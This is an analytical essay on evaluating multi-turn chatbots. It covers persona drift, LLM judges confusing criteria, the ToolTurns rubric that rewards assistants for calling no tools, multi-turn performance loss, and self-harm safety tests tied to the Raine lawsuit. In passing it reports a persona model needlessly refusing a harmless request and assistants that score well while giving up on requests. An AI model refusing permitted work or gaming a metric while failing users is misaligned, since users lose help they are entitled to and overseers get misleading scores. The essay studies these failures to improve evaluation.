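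The reported difference in average overall quality was not significant, so the decline would have been easy to miss. (In a regression of this form, the cited coefficient may describe the gap at the start rather than the average gap.) The trend was also less clear when raters chose the better reply at each turn, since their choices did not change significantly over the dialogue. The result comes from one scenario and a measure of general quality, so it is more useful as an example of the method than for predicting the size of a brand-voice problem.

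A slope helps only if the per-turn score changes when the voice does. The gift conversation could open with "Good morning. We would be pleased to help you choose a present" and end with "Ooh, the red one! We love it, go for it!" Snowglobe's prompt specifies a voice that is friendly but professional. The opening leans toward professional and the ending toward friendly, and a judge that sees them separately could reasonably give each a 4. If the replies in between also score 4, the slope is zero, even though anyone who compares the first and last replies will notice that they sound like different people.

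Comparing first and last replies has its own problem, because a greeting and a goodbye differ anyway. Asking the same question at different points, as Li, Liu and colleagues did, avoids this. *SPASM* (2026) describes a version for persona-driven chatbots, which answer a few test questions before the conversation and again during it. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates:

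drift at turn t = cosine distance between the answer at turn t and the answer before the conversation

The area under the resulting curve measures total drift. A shop could do something similar by cutting off logged conversations at several points and asking the same question about delivery times at each. But embedding distance mostly reflects meaning, so a judge that compares the tone of two answers would suit brand voice better.

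An assistant should sometimes change its tone. If the customer mentions on turn 8 that the wedding is off, the assistant should stop sounding delighted. The comparison can only show that the tone changed, so someone still has to decide whether the change was appropriate.

### Consistent with the brand or with itself

An assistant can also keep one steady voice that is the wrong one. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, measure these two kinds of consistency separately:

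prompt-to-line consistency = lines that fit the assigned persona ÷ all of the speaker's lines

line-to-line consistency = lines that contradict none of the speaker's earlier lines ÷ all of the speaker's lines after the first

In one test, three small open models played a patient, a student or a chat partner in dialogues of 10 to 60 lines. As a chat partner, Llama-8B scored 0.992 on line-to-line consistency but only 0.619 on prompt-to-line consistency. It almost never contradicted itself, but more than a third of its lines conflicted with its persona. When it played a student, the same model scored about 0.8 on both measures.

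One of their sample conversations shows how a false persona can stay consistent. The model was playing Ethan, who works on sustainability at a brewery in Wisconsin. In his first line he said he came from the Pacific Northwest and worked in search and rescue, and he built on that story for the rest of the conversation. The judge flagged only his first two lines. It passed the next three, which were about conservation and community work and suited Ethan well enough when read alone, and the conversation scored 0.6.

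The prompt-to-line judge is given each line without the surrounding conversation, like the narrowest per-turn brand-voice judges. A line-to-line check would not have helped with Ethan, because his story was consistent. This one would also miss the gift assistant's change of tone, because it is prompted to look for clear conflicts between lines, and being formal on turn 1 and giddy on turn 10 isn't a contradiction in that sense. A team that cares about a steady tone has to write its own judge question about it.

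### Keeping the persona and following instructions

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models with a persona generally followed instructions less well than the same models without one. The gap was smaller for larger models but remained significant even for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In one example, that model was playing Juno MacGuff, the sarcastic teenager from the film *Juno*, when the user asked for Minnie Mouse's home address. It refused, saying it was not some Disney character's personal assistant. That reply deserves a high score for style but doesn't help the user. Without the persona, the model answered that Minnie lives in Mickey's Toontown.

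An assistant that drifts from its brand persona doesn't reliably become more useful. In the interview dialogues, answers to general requests improved toward the no-persona level as the character faded, as expected if the persona gets in the way. In the dialogues made up of user requests, quality rose at first and then declined, with or without a persona, so the length of the conversation itself seems to lower quality. A stricter test, which checks exact constraints such as using four different conjunctions, showed no clear trend in the interviews and a steady decline in the request dialogues.

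A score for style and a score for doing what the customer asked can still move in opposite directions. It is unclear how often this happens with real brand voices. Playing a sarcastic or villainous character can make a model less helpful, but a brand voice defined partly as "helpful" should conflict with instructions much less.

### What else enters a style score

A drop in a brand-voice score late in a conversation shows that the tone got worse only if the judge can separate style from other qualities. Research on judges gives some reason to doubt that they can.

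In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score summaries on fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency. Most of its scores on different criteria correlated with each other significantly more than human experts' scores did. Some correlation is legitimate because good summaries tend to be good in several ways, so the comparison with human scores is important. In its explanations, GPT-3.5 also brought other criteria into its assessment of the one it was supposed to score.

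The paper then describes a more direct test with 18 kinds of edit, each meant to damage one quality and leave unrelated ones alone. For example, awkward inversions should lower the fluency score, while a changed fact should lower the score for factual agreement but not the one for fluency. The paper reports that even GPT-4 confused criteria. A team could run the same test on brand voice by taking an on-brand reply, changing "three to five working days" to "thirty to fifty", and checking whether the style score changes.

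*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied four judge models on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark built from 500 difficult user questions. The judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation was above 0.93. Some of this correlation may be real, since a stronger model could well write answers that are both more accurate and better styled.

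*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), an earlier paper with the same first author, examines one judge, GPT-4o, in more detail. It applies factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many scores, to 12,000 judgments. Style, correctness and completeness all belonged mainly to the same dimension, with loadings of 0.81, 0.81 and 0.84 out of a maximum of 1. The full set of loadings implies a correlation of about 0.81 between style and correctness, and about −0.29 between style and conciseness. So GPT-4o distinguished some criteria, but its style scores largely followed correctness and tended to be lower for concise answers. A brand that wants short replies should check whether its judge also gives concise answers lower style scores.

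Feuer and colleagues also tested whether the judges' overall verdicts followed from their own scores on the five criteria. They predicted the verdicts from those scores using a regression with squared terms and interactions, then measured how much of the variation in verdicts it left unexplained. The unexplained share ranged from 26.2% for GPT-4o-mini to 90.5% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning switched off.

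*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) attributes this unexplained share to influences outside the rubric. That claim is too strong, because random inconsistency would also leave variation unexplained. The judges were also told to consider how much each criterion mattered for the type of question, so a single set of weights for all questions wouldn't fully explain the scores of even a judge that followed the rubric faithfully. These explanations could plausibly account for much of the 26%, but they are less convincing for 90%.

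Confusion between criteria might even reduce masking. If a style judge also marks down wrong answers, the brand-voice score will reflect some failures it wasn't meant to measure. That wouldn't have helped in the kettle case, where each reply looked correct as well as polite. Any drop in the score would also be as ambiguous as Lumivate's brand-voice label.

### A well-calibrated yes/no check

A carefully tested yes/no style check may still be reliable. The judges in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* were older or fairly small models, and they compared long answers on five broad criteria at once. Correctness is much less likely to affect the verdict on a question like "Does this reply use slang?" But asking about one criterion at a time may not be enough by itself. When Feuer and colleagues scored the criteria separately, the raw scores changed considerably but the ranking of the models stayed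 much the same.

Judges look better in the drift experiments. The judge used by Luz de Araujo and colleagues reached a respectable kappa of 0.65 against one author's ratings of 250 responses. Abdulhai and colleagues used a yes/no judge that agreed with people on prompt-to-line consistency in 75% to 90% of cases, depending on the task. Their summary figures are harder to use because the average kappa between judge and humans is 0.55 in the table but 0.40 in the text. In both versions, people agreed with each other less than with the judge, so part of the difficulty is that "in character" is a matter of opinion.

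When a team calibrates its check against human labels, the sample should include replies from late in long conversations, where off-brand replies are likely to be more common. Calibration can correct errors about single replies, but it doesn't make the check compare replies with each other. A calibrated check would still correctly pass all ten of the gift assistant's replies.

The results also apply only to the judge and prompt that the team tested. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) had ten reasoning models give yes/no verdicts on whether 600 answers were accurate. Changes to the setup rarely affected how often the judges were right, but they had a large effect on leniency, which fell by 28.9 percentage points with detailed prompts and differed by up to 56.1 points between models. Those verdicts were about facts, and verdicts on style may behave differently. Still,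 a team that replaces its judge model between two releases could see the brand-voice pass rate jump even if the assistant hasn't changed. To find out whether the judge or the assistant caused the jump, the team would have to run the new judge on the old conversations too.

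## Dialogue quality and completed requests in ToolTurns

A team that finds a brand-voice metric too narrow may switch to a broader rubric that also covers whether replies are relevant, correct and efficient. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) scored nine models on a rubric of this kind and separately judged whether each model had done what the user asked. The model with the highest rubric score fully met only 56.3% of requests, the second-lowest share of the nine.

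ToolTurns is a set of 2,620 test problems. Each one gives the assistant an average of 26.5 functions to call, such as ones that look up sports fixtures or phone specifications. Another language model plays the user, whose opening request leaves out details that the assistant needs. In one problem, the user has heard that there's a big game coming up and asks when it is. The user is supposed to mention the Los Angeles Lakers and October only when the assistant asks. After the assistant gives a final answer, the user makes a follow-up request that builds on the conversation, and later a second one. Every dialogue therefore contains three requests, each of which can take several turns.

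### Two scores for each dialogue

An LLM judge marks the dialogue from 0 to 1 on five rubric categories, which the software then combines:

rubric score = 0.30 × correctness + 0.20 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance + 0.20 × efficiency + 0.10 × adaptability

The judge's prompts define these metrics more narrowly than their names suggest. Relevance means that the assistant's tool calls suited the request, and correctness means that it used the tools' output accurately. Consistency means not contradicting earlier statements based on that output, efficiency means avoiding redundant calls, and adaptability means reacting sensibly to errors and vague requests. None of the five metrics measures whether the user got what they wanted.

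To measure task success, the judge reads one request at a time, with its messages and tool calls, and answers yes only if the assistant fully met the request.

| Model | Rubric score | Requests met | All three met | Tool calls per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.817 | 56.3% | 26.0% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.809 | 69.6% | 39.8% | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.759 | 67.5% | 36.4% | 10.6 |
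| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.740 | 64.5% | 33.9% | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.709 | 61.0% | 29.0% | 10.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.693 | 55.2% | 24.9% | 10.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.685 | 67.9% | 37.7% | 17.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.683 | 60.9% | 29.3% | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.646 | 57.0% | 25.1% | 15.6 |

GLM-5.2 comes seventh on the rubric and second on task success. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.23, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

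That correlation is imprecise because it comes from only nine models, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.8. Two models also account for most of the disagreement. Leaving out GPT-5.4-mini raises the correlation to 0.64, and leaving out GLM-5.2 as well raises it to 0.89. For the other seven models, the rubric would have been a decent guide to completed requests.

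But the rubric doesn't reliably distinguish the top-scoring models, which is a problem for a team choosing between them. GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8, but Gholami and colleagues don't treat small differences in the second decimal place as meaningful, so the two are effectively tied. A team with only the rubric scores would have thought them equally good and might have chosen the cheaper one, whose request completion rate was 13.3 percentage points lower.

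The correlation also compares models' averages, so it doesn't show how well the rubric separates good dialogues from bad ones. The rubric did fairly well on the basketball problem, where the two assistants that met all three requests scored 0.85 and 0.80, and the one that met none scored 0.43. The main exception was Opus 4.8, which scored 0.80 but met only one request. One of its failures was an honest partial answer, in which it gave the game's date and said it couldn't confirm the starting time.

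### Where the rubric's points come from

A rubric category affects the comparison between models only if their scores on it differ. Its largest possible effect is its weight multiplied by the gap between the best and worst models' scores on that category.

| Category | Weight | Range of model averages | Largest effect on total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 0.20 | 0.433 to 0.696 | 0.053 |
| Correctness | 0.30 | 0.708 to 0.866 | 0.047 |
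| Relevance | 0.20 | 0.581 to 0.788 | 0.041 |
| Adaptability | 0.10 | 0.569 to 0.908 | 0.034 |
| Consistency | 0.20 | 0.836 to 0.924 | 0.018 |

Efficiency has the largest effect on the overall score differences, even though correctness carries more weight. GPT-5.4-mini leads GLM-5.2 by 0.132 overall, and efficiency accounts for 0.051 of that. Its efficiency advantage over Opus 4.8 adds 0.018 to its overall score, more than twice its overall lead over that model.

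Efficiency is only part of the explanation. If that category were removed and the other weights scaled up to compensate, GPT-5.4-mini would still come second, and the correlation with task success would rise only to about 0.52.

The number of tool calls explains more, since ranking the models from fewest calls to most gives almost the same order as the rubric, with a correlation of 0.90. This makes sense because after each call the assistant has to report the result accurately and avoid contradicting it later, so every call can lose it marks for correctness and consistency as well as efficiency.

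The prompts also give full marks for some kinds of inaction. Efficiency is 1.0 if the assistant never used a tool, "even if tools should have been used". Consistency is 1.0 if it never reused a tool's result, and correctness is 1.0 if it used no tools and its answer didn't rely on any. If the assistant needed tools and called none, only relevance is certain to drop to 0. A judge that followed these rules literally would give at least 0.70 to an assistant that called no tools and answered nothing, as long as it was polite. Four of the nine models average below 0.70.

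GPT-5.4-mini shows a less extreme form of the same tendency. It made no tool call for 28.3% of opening requests, compared with 1.1% to 9.2% for the other models, and it met only 44.3% of the requests where it made no call. It met 57.6% of opening requests overall, which implies about 63% when it did use tools. That is still below every other model's overall rate on opening requests, so skipping tools explains only part of its deficit.

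How often an assistant gives up predicts task success much better than the rubric does. Assistants close a request by calling a "finish" function, which includes an option to give up. The share of finish calls that used this option ranks the models almost exactly in reverse order of task success, with a correlation of −0.93. A team can compute this share from its logs without an LLM judge. It would be risky as a release gate, though, because an assistant could also lower its give-up rate by making up answers.

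Gholami and colleagues scored simulated users with a separate rubric, which had a similar weakness. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B scored almost the same as simulated users, at 0.858 and 0.862, even though GPT-4o-mini's messages contained half as many concrete references, such as names and identifiers. Vague messages are hard to mark down because they contain little that could be wrong.

### A dialogue that scores 0.925 and meets no requests

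In another problem, a user wants a new smartphone from a particular brand. GPT-5.4-mini asks which brand, and the user names Samsung's Galaxy S23 and asks about its features. The assistant calls a function that lists phone brands, but the list breaks off at Lenovo, before Samsung.

The assistant then asks whether it should carry on and find Samsung in the list. The user says yes. The assistant calls the same function, gets the same incomplete list and gives up, explaining that it couldn't confirm the Samsung entry and inviting the user to try again. For each of the two follow-up requests, it fetches the list once more and gives up again. The judge scores the dialogue as follows:

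0.30 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.925

Most of these marks are reasonable given the prompts. The assistant reported the tool's output accurately, never contradicted itself, and called a suitable function. Fetching the same list four times lowered its score only slightly because the efficiency prompt allows repeated calls after an incomplete result. The 0.75 for adaptability is harder to defend, since the assistant never tried anything else when the list failed. But adaptability makes up only a tenth of the overall score, which would still have been 0.85 with a 0 for adaptability.

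Opus 4.8 scored 0.60 on the same problem and met all three requests. It guessed brand numbers that weren't in the list and got back unusable or mislabeled phone records. It then told the user that the database wasn't returning reliable Samsung records and described the Galaxy S23 from its own knowledge. The rubric judge marked it down for relevance and correctness, but the task-success judge accepted the answer.

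Opus 4.8's success is debatable because no tool confirmed its description. General knowledge is probably good enough for the screen size of a phone released in 2023, but a shop would want an assistant to admit failure rather than guess today's price. Gholami and colleagues say the example illustrates how the two metrics work and doesn't settle which assistant behaved better. GPT-5.4-mini's result is less debatable, since the user made three requests and learned nothing about the phone.

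GPT-5.4-mini scored at least 0.9 while failing all three requests in only 63 of its 2,620 dialogues, or 2.4%. Such cases show the mechanism clearly, but they are too rare to explain most of the gap between the two rankings.

### How far to trust the two judges

Both scores come from LLM judges, which agreed with human labels more on task success (kappa 0.68) than on the rubric (kappa 0.53, in a version that gives partial credit for near misses). Some of the disagreement between the two scores is therefore judge error. Random errors would mostly cancel out over 2,620 dialogues and are unlikely to move a model from eighth place to first, but systematic errors could, and kappa doesn't rule them out.

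GPT-OSS is both the judge and one of the nine models. It showed no obvious sign of favoring itself, ranking itself sixth on the rubric and last on task success. The last place probably understates its ability, because in 56.1% of its dialogues it gave an answer as plain text instead of calling the finish function. This left the request open, and the judge often scored whatever the model said last.

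More seriously, the two judges work from different evidence. The rubric judge receives the whole dialogue, while the task-success judge receives only the part belonging to the current request. In one dialogue, a tool reported that the user's wallet held 2.50 ETH, a cryptocurrency. When the user then asked for a breakdown, a different tool returned an empty list, and Gemma 4 repeated the earlier figure. The task-success judge failed the request and labeled the figure fabricated because it hadn't received the tool result from the previous request. Gemma 4's answer may still have been inadequate, since it didn't address the conflict between the tool results, but the figure did come from a tool.

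The task-success judge can also be wrong when it has the relevant record. In one dialogue, a time-zone tool applied winter time to a date in September, and Opus 4.8 corrected the mistake. The judge failed the request because the answer didn't match the tool's output. The rubric judge gave the same dialogue 0.95, which seems more accurate. Other designs avoid some of these errors by checking the final state of a database, but most ToolTurns requests ask for information and don't change a database.

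### From single requests to whole conversations

Opus 4.8 met 69.6% of requests but completed only 39.8% of dialogues. Any team that averages scores over turns faces the same kind of gap, whose size depends on how the failures are distributed.

Suppose a per-turn check passes 95% of turns and every conversation has ten turns. In 100 conversations there are 1,000 turns, 50 of which fail. If the failures are packed together as tightly as possible, they fill five conversations and leave the other 95 clean. If they are spread as widely as possible, they affect 50 conversations. The same reasoning works for any failure rate *f* and number of turns *n*:

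*f* ≤ share of conversations with at least one failure ≤ *n* × *f* (or 100%, if that is lower)

If each turn fails independently with the same probability, the share is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

When 95% of turns pass, anywhere from 5% to 50% of ten-turn conversations could contain a failed turn. A team that stores per-turn scores can count these conversations directly. When nothing else is known, a reasonable guess is about 40%, which assumes that turns fail independently. Under the same assumption, about 99% of turns would have to pass to keep 90% of ten-turn conversations free of failures.

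If Opus 4.8's three requests succeeded independently, it would complete 0.696³, or about 34%, of dialogues. The observed 39.8% is somewhat higher, so its failures cluster a little. Its success rates of 74.7% on opening requests, 65.4% on first follow-ups and 68.6% on second follow-ups would allow it to complete anywhere from 8.7% to 65.4% of dialogues. Gholami and colleagues suggest that some problems are harder than others, or that an assistant that finds the right tool early tends to keep succeeding. The broken phone list was one hard problem, since it affected every request in the dialogue.

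This arithmetic covers only failures that the per-turn check can detect. Every reply in the kettle conversation passed, so the calculation would predict no failed conversations. It can also overestimate failures, because an assistant sometimes repairs a bad turn in the next one, and a judge sometimes marks a good turn as failed.

Averaging over criteria can also hide a major failure on one of them. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) avoid averaging for this reason in *EVA-Bench*, a benchmark for voice assistants that talk to customers. A conversation passes on accuracy only if it meets separate thresholds for completing the task, staying faithful to policy and tool results, and speaking key details correctly. They also run each scenario several times. Across 12 systems, the median gap between peak and consistent success on accuracy was 0.44, so one successful run of a scenario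 is weak evidence that an assistant will succeed the next time.

### The same task in one message or in pieces

All nine models in ToolTurns did worse on follow-ups than on opening requests. On average they met 67.9% of opening requests and 59.4% of follow-ups, a drop of 8.5 percentage points. The follow-ups are different requests and may be harder, so the drop is not proof that conversation itself makes models worse.

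The missing evidence from earlier requests may also exaggerate the drop. A keyword search found that the judge flagged invented or unsupported content in 16.5% of failed follow-ups, compared with 7.3% of failed opening requests. Under the extreme assumption that every such flag on a follow-up was wrong and the assistant had met the request, the average for follow-ups would rise by about 6.7 points, removing most of the drop.

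In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled comparison that kept the task the same and changed only how the user presented it. They took about 600 instructions from existing tests, such as to write a database query or solve a maths problem, and split each into pieces that together contain the same information.

In one example, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he will take to have 60. When the problem is split across turns, the simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, then reveals at most one fact per turn. An assistant that works out an answer before the user mentions melting will say three hours, but the right answer is five.

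Each model received the original instruction in one message, its reworded pieces as a bulleted list in one message, or those pieces spread over several turns. The bulleted list controls for the rewording. If a model does well with the list but badly over several turns, the wording of the pieces can't be the reason. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, ran each condition ten times per instruction, and simulated more than 200,000 conversations. They scored most tasks by running the code or comparing the answer with a reference, so their results depend less on LLM judges than the ToolTurns results do.

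Models kept 95.1% of their original performance when given the bulleted list, but lost an average of 39% of it when the pieces were spread over several turns. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on maths. Performance fell even though the scoring favored the conversations, where an assistant could attempt an answer at every turn and receive credit for its best one.

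### Ability and reliability

Laban and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, split this loss into two parts. For each instruction they took the ten scores from repeated runs and defined:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Spreading the pieces over several turns lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. The paper concludes that the models mostly keep the ability to do the task but become much less reliable.

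Part of that conclusion follows from the definitions. Most of the tasks are pass/fail, scored 0 or 100. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it gets the whole instruction at once, but in only three when it gets the instruction in pieces. Its aptitude is 100 in both cases, while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. The split would show no loss of ability, although a customer who tries once now has a 30% chance of success instead of near certainty. Aptitude means only that the model sometimes succeeds, so "less reliable" should not be read as a milder problem than "less able".

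The models often proposed full answers before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then built on their own wrong attempts. When the simulated user restated everything in a final message, GPT-4o recovered only about half of the performance it had lost on four of the tasks. This suggests that forgetting is not the only problem, since the model still did worse than when it received all the facts at the start.

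Real users might do better or worse than the simulated one. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) notes that the simulated user is passive and never corrects a wrong assumption. It attributes the lost performance mainly to a mismatch between what users express and how models interpret it, and recovers much of it by rewriting the user's messages. A real customer might well object to "three hours" and mention the melting again. But real customers also change their minds and leave out details entirely, and the simulated user does neither. Laban and colleagues think their figures are more likely to understate the problem than overstate it.

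The experiment applies when the right result depends on facts from several turns, such as a coffee order built up item by item around an allergy. It has little bearing on conversations made up of separate requests, such as when a customer asks about opening hours and then about parking.

### Tests on newer models

The original experiment used models from 2025 or earlier. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the tests on newer models and found a loss of 33% instead of 39%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Part of the improvement may come from a different baseline, because the article compares results for the pieces with those for the bulleted list rather than the original instruction. Measured against the list, the older models' average loss would have been about 36%.

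*Found in Conversation* (2026) found losses of at least 31% on maths problems before any special training, then trained models on multi-turn conversations and recovered 75% to 100% of the loss. Training therefore seems able to reduce the weakness, at least on short problems with a definite answer. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) found that the loss persists when models can look up documents, and that a system's quality on single questions doesn't predict how well it maintains that quality over several turns.

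The most recent of these tests also checked whether the models' own earlier replies cause the loss. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the same 627 instructions whole and in pieces. How much a model's score dropped when the instructions came in pieces depended on the model and the task, and a better score on whole instructions didn't mean a smaller drop. They then replayed the conversations with every earlier assistant reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged". This raised the average score by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the models' earlier replies do some harm but don't explain most of the loss.

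Replacing one reply at a time had a larger effect in some conversations. Of 237 selected conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version, 63.7% had at least one reply whose replacement improved the result. On the pass/fail tasks, replacing a single reply turned failure into success in 48.4% of conversations. These figures are somewhat high because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation, and models can give different answers to the same input even at their most deterministic setting. Still, a single early reply may have decided the outcome in many of these conversations, and a per-turn average gives that reply no more weight than any other.

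## Self-harm safety tests on single messages and on conversations

Safety tests for chatbots often grade one reply to one message, as a per-turn brand-voice score does. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main ChatGPT model until GPT-5 became the default in August 2025, reportedly scored 100% on a single-message test made up of requests for self-harm instructions. It scored 73.5% on a test made up of longer conversations.

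Both scores appear in a lawsuit that Matthew and Maria Raine filed against OpenAI on August 26, 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their lawyers cite the scores as evidence that OpenAI tested the model the wrong way.

### The 100% and the 73.5%

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the October 2025 version of the suit, attributes both scores to the GPT-5 system card, the document in which OpenAI reported the model's safety tests on August 7, 2025. In the first test, the model responded to a single harmful request, and in the second, it responded within a conversation of several rounds. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had evaluated GPT-4o's safety "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts". Hendrix (2025), in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, quotes the same argument from the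 original complaint.

The two tests differ in difficulty as well as length. The conversations appear to come from OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, which OpenAI describes in the GPT-5.1 system card as "more challenging" and representative of difficult examples from real use. The conversational format alone therefore can't explain the gap of 26.5 percentage points. For example, if GPT-4o scored 80% on equally difficult single messages, most of the gap would come from difficulty.

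A comparison like the one by Laban and colleagues could separate the two by putting everything the user revealed during the conversation into one long message that ends with the same request. Deleting the earlier messages would not work, because they can change what the right answer is. For example, an otherwise ordinary request for help with a letter to one's family becomes alarming after an hour of messages about hopelessness. OpenAI makes the same general point in a 2026 post about training ChatGPT for sensitive conversations.

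The complaint describes both scores as success at "identifying" self-harm content, which is probably inaccurate. In an October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI calls its main metric "not_unsafe", meaning that an LLM judge checks that the model did not produce anything the company's policy disallows. If the August scores used the same metric, GPT-4o broke the policy in about one test conversation in four. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so this figure does not estimate the rate in ordinary use.

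A model that refused every request would also score 100% on such a metric, much as an assistant in ToolTurns could earn marks by doing nothing. The scores also don't fully support the lawyers' inference about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. The card was published 15 months after the model's launch, and the single-prompt test it reports may not have been the only one.

### What OpenAI said about long conversations

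There is better evidence that conversation length matters. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. OpenAI's example was that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many messages. OpenAI didn't give a failure rate or say how long a conversation has to be before the safeguards weaken.

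The Raines' lawyers accept that this weakness exists, but call the emphasis on it a distraction. They allege that the more serious fault was OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to drop a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. They also allege that ChatGPT often gave Adam Raine no warning, even in a first exchange. If so, a single-message test with the right criterion could have found some of the failures.

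A model could get a perfect single-prompt score even if that allegation is true, because a reply can omit a warning without containing anything disallowed. A judge that compares replies with a company's policy also cannot detect a fault in the policy itself. This limitation would explain only part of what the lawyers describe, since they say the new instructions still told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm.

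### Flags on individual messages

Edelson PC also alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image that Adam Raine sent. By the firm's count, the software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 by April 2025, but OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. The last image he uploaded allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk, despite months of messages that would have made its meaning clear.

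If this account is right, the flags were much like the bug notes at Lumivate, which recorded possible faults that the release gate ignored. The unit of measurement also matters, because a rule that acted only on messages scored above 90% would have picked out 23 separate messages over several months, while a weekly count of all flags would have shown a roughly eightfold rise.

It is less clear how well the software detected self-harm messages. *News Alert* (2025), the plaintiffs' note to the press, puts Adam Raine's use in April at 300 chats a day, with self-harm language in 17% of them. That would be about 350 chats with self-harm language a week, compared with "over 20" flags. The two counts may use different definitions, or 300 may have been a peak. If neither is the case, the software missed most of the relevant messages, and connecting its flags to an intervention would have fixed only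 part of the problem.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI, in a November court filing, called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT caused it. According to the filing, the chatbot directed the teen to seek help more than 100 times, and he had told it about risk factors that predated his use of it by several years. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes, via NBC News, the company's further argument that his "misuse" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm.

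The 100 referrals and the 377 flags are both counts of individual messages, and neither can settle the dispute. A chatbot could recommend a helpline 100 times and still give dangerous replies in between. Hundreds of flags on a user's messages don't show how the chatbot answered them.

No trial has tested these claims. On February 3, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped the Raine case with 11 others over Matthew Raine's opposition and paused them all until a judge was assigned to the group. In July, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, and that the litigation could last years. In August, the court was still settling who would lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San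 Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

### Claude models on three tests

GPT-4o's two scores come from different tests. Comparing several models on the same tests is more informative, because whatever makes a test hard then applies to all of them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published such a comparison in a December 2025 post on protecting users' well-being.

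Anthropic's first test sends Claude a single message. The second is a multi-turn conversation in which the user gradually shares more. The third uses real conversations about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles, which users had shared through a feedback button. Anthropic had a newer model continue these conversations from the middle, after older Claude models had written the earlier replies and sometimes handled the conversations badly. The table gives the share of appropriate responses, and its single-message column covers only requests that involve clear risk.

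| Model | Single message | Multi-turn conversation | Continuing a real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The three models score within 1.5 points of each other on single messages, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores is 30 points in the multi-turn conversations and 55 points when the models continue a real conversation. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 are practically tied on single messages but differ by 18 points when continuing a real conversation, so a buyer who looked only at single-message scores would have had no reason to prefer either.

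The single-message test looks somewhat better when judged by failure rates. Opus 4.1 failed 2.8% of the time and Opus 4.5 failed 1.4%, half as often. In the multi-turn conversations, the failure rate fell from 44% to 14%, and in the real ones it fell from 64% to 9%. All three tests show that Opus 4.5 improved on Opus 4.1, but the single-message test makes a large improvement look like a small difference that is easy to dismiss as noise.

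These figures show little sign of a Goodhart effect. If training had broken the link between single-message scores and behavior in conversations, we would expect the scores to improve while behavior in conversations stayed the same or got worse. Both improved between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. A simpler explanation is that the single-message scores were already near the maximum, although three models are too few to rule out a weakening link.

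The size of the differences is uncertain because Anthropic doesn't state in its post how many scenarios it used. If it used 50 for each model, the 30-point gap between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 in multi-turn conversations would be about three and a half times its standard error, and very unlikely to be chance. The eight-point gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 would be about one standard error, and could easily be chance.

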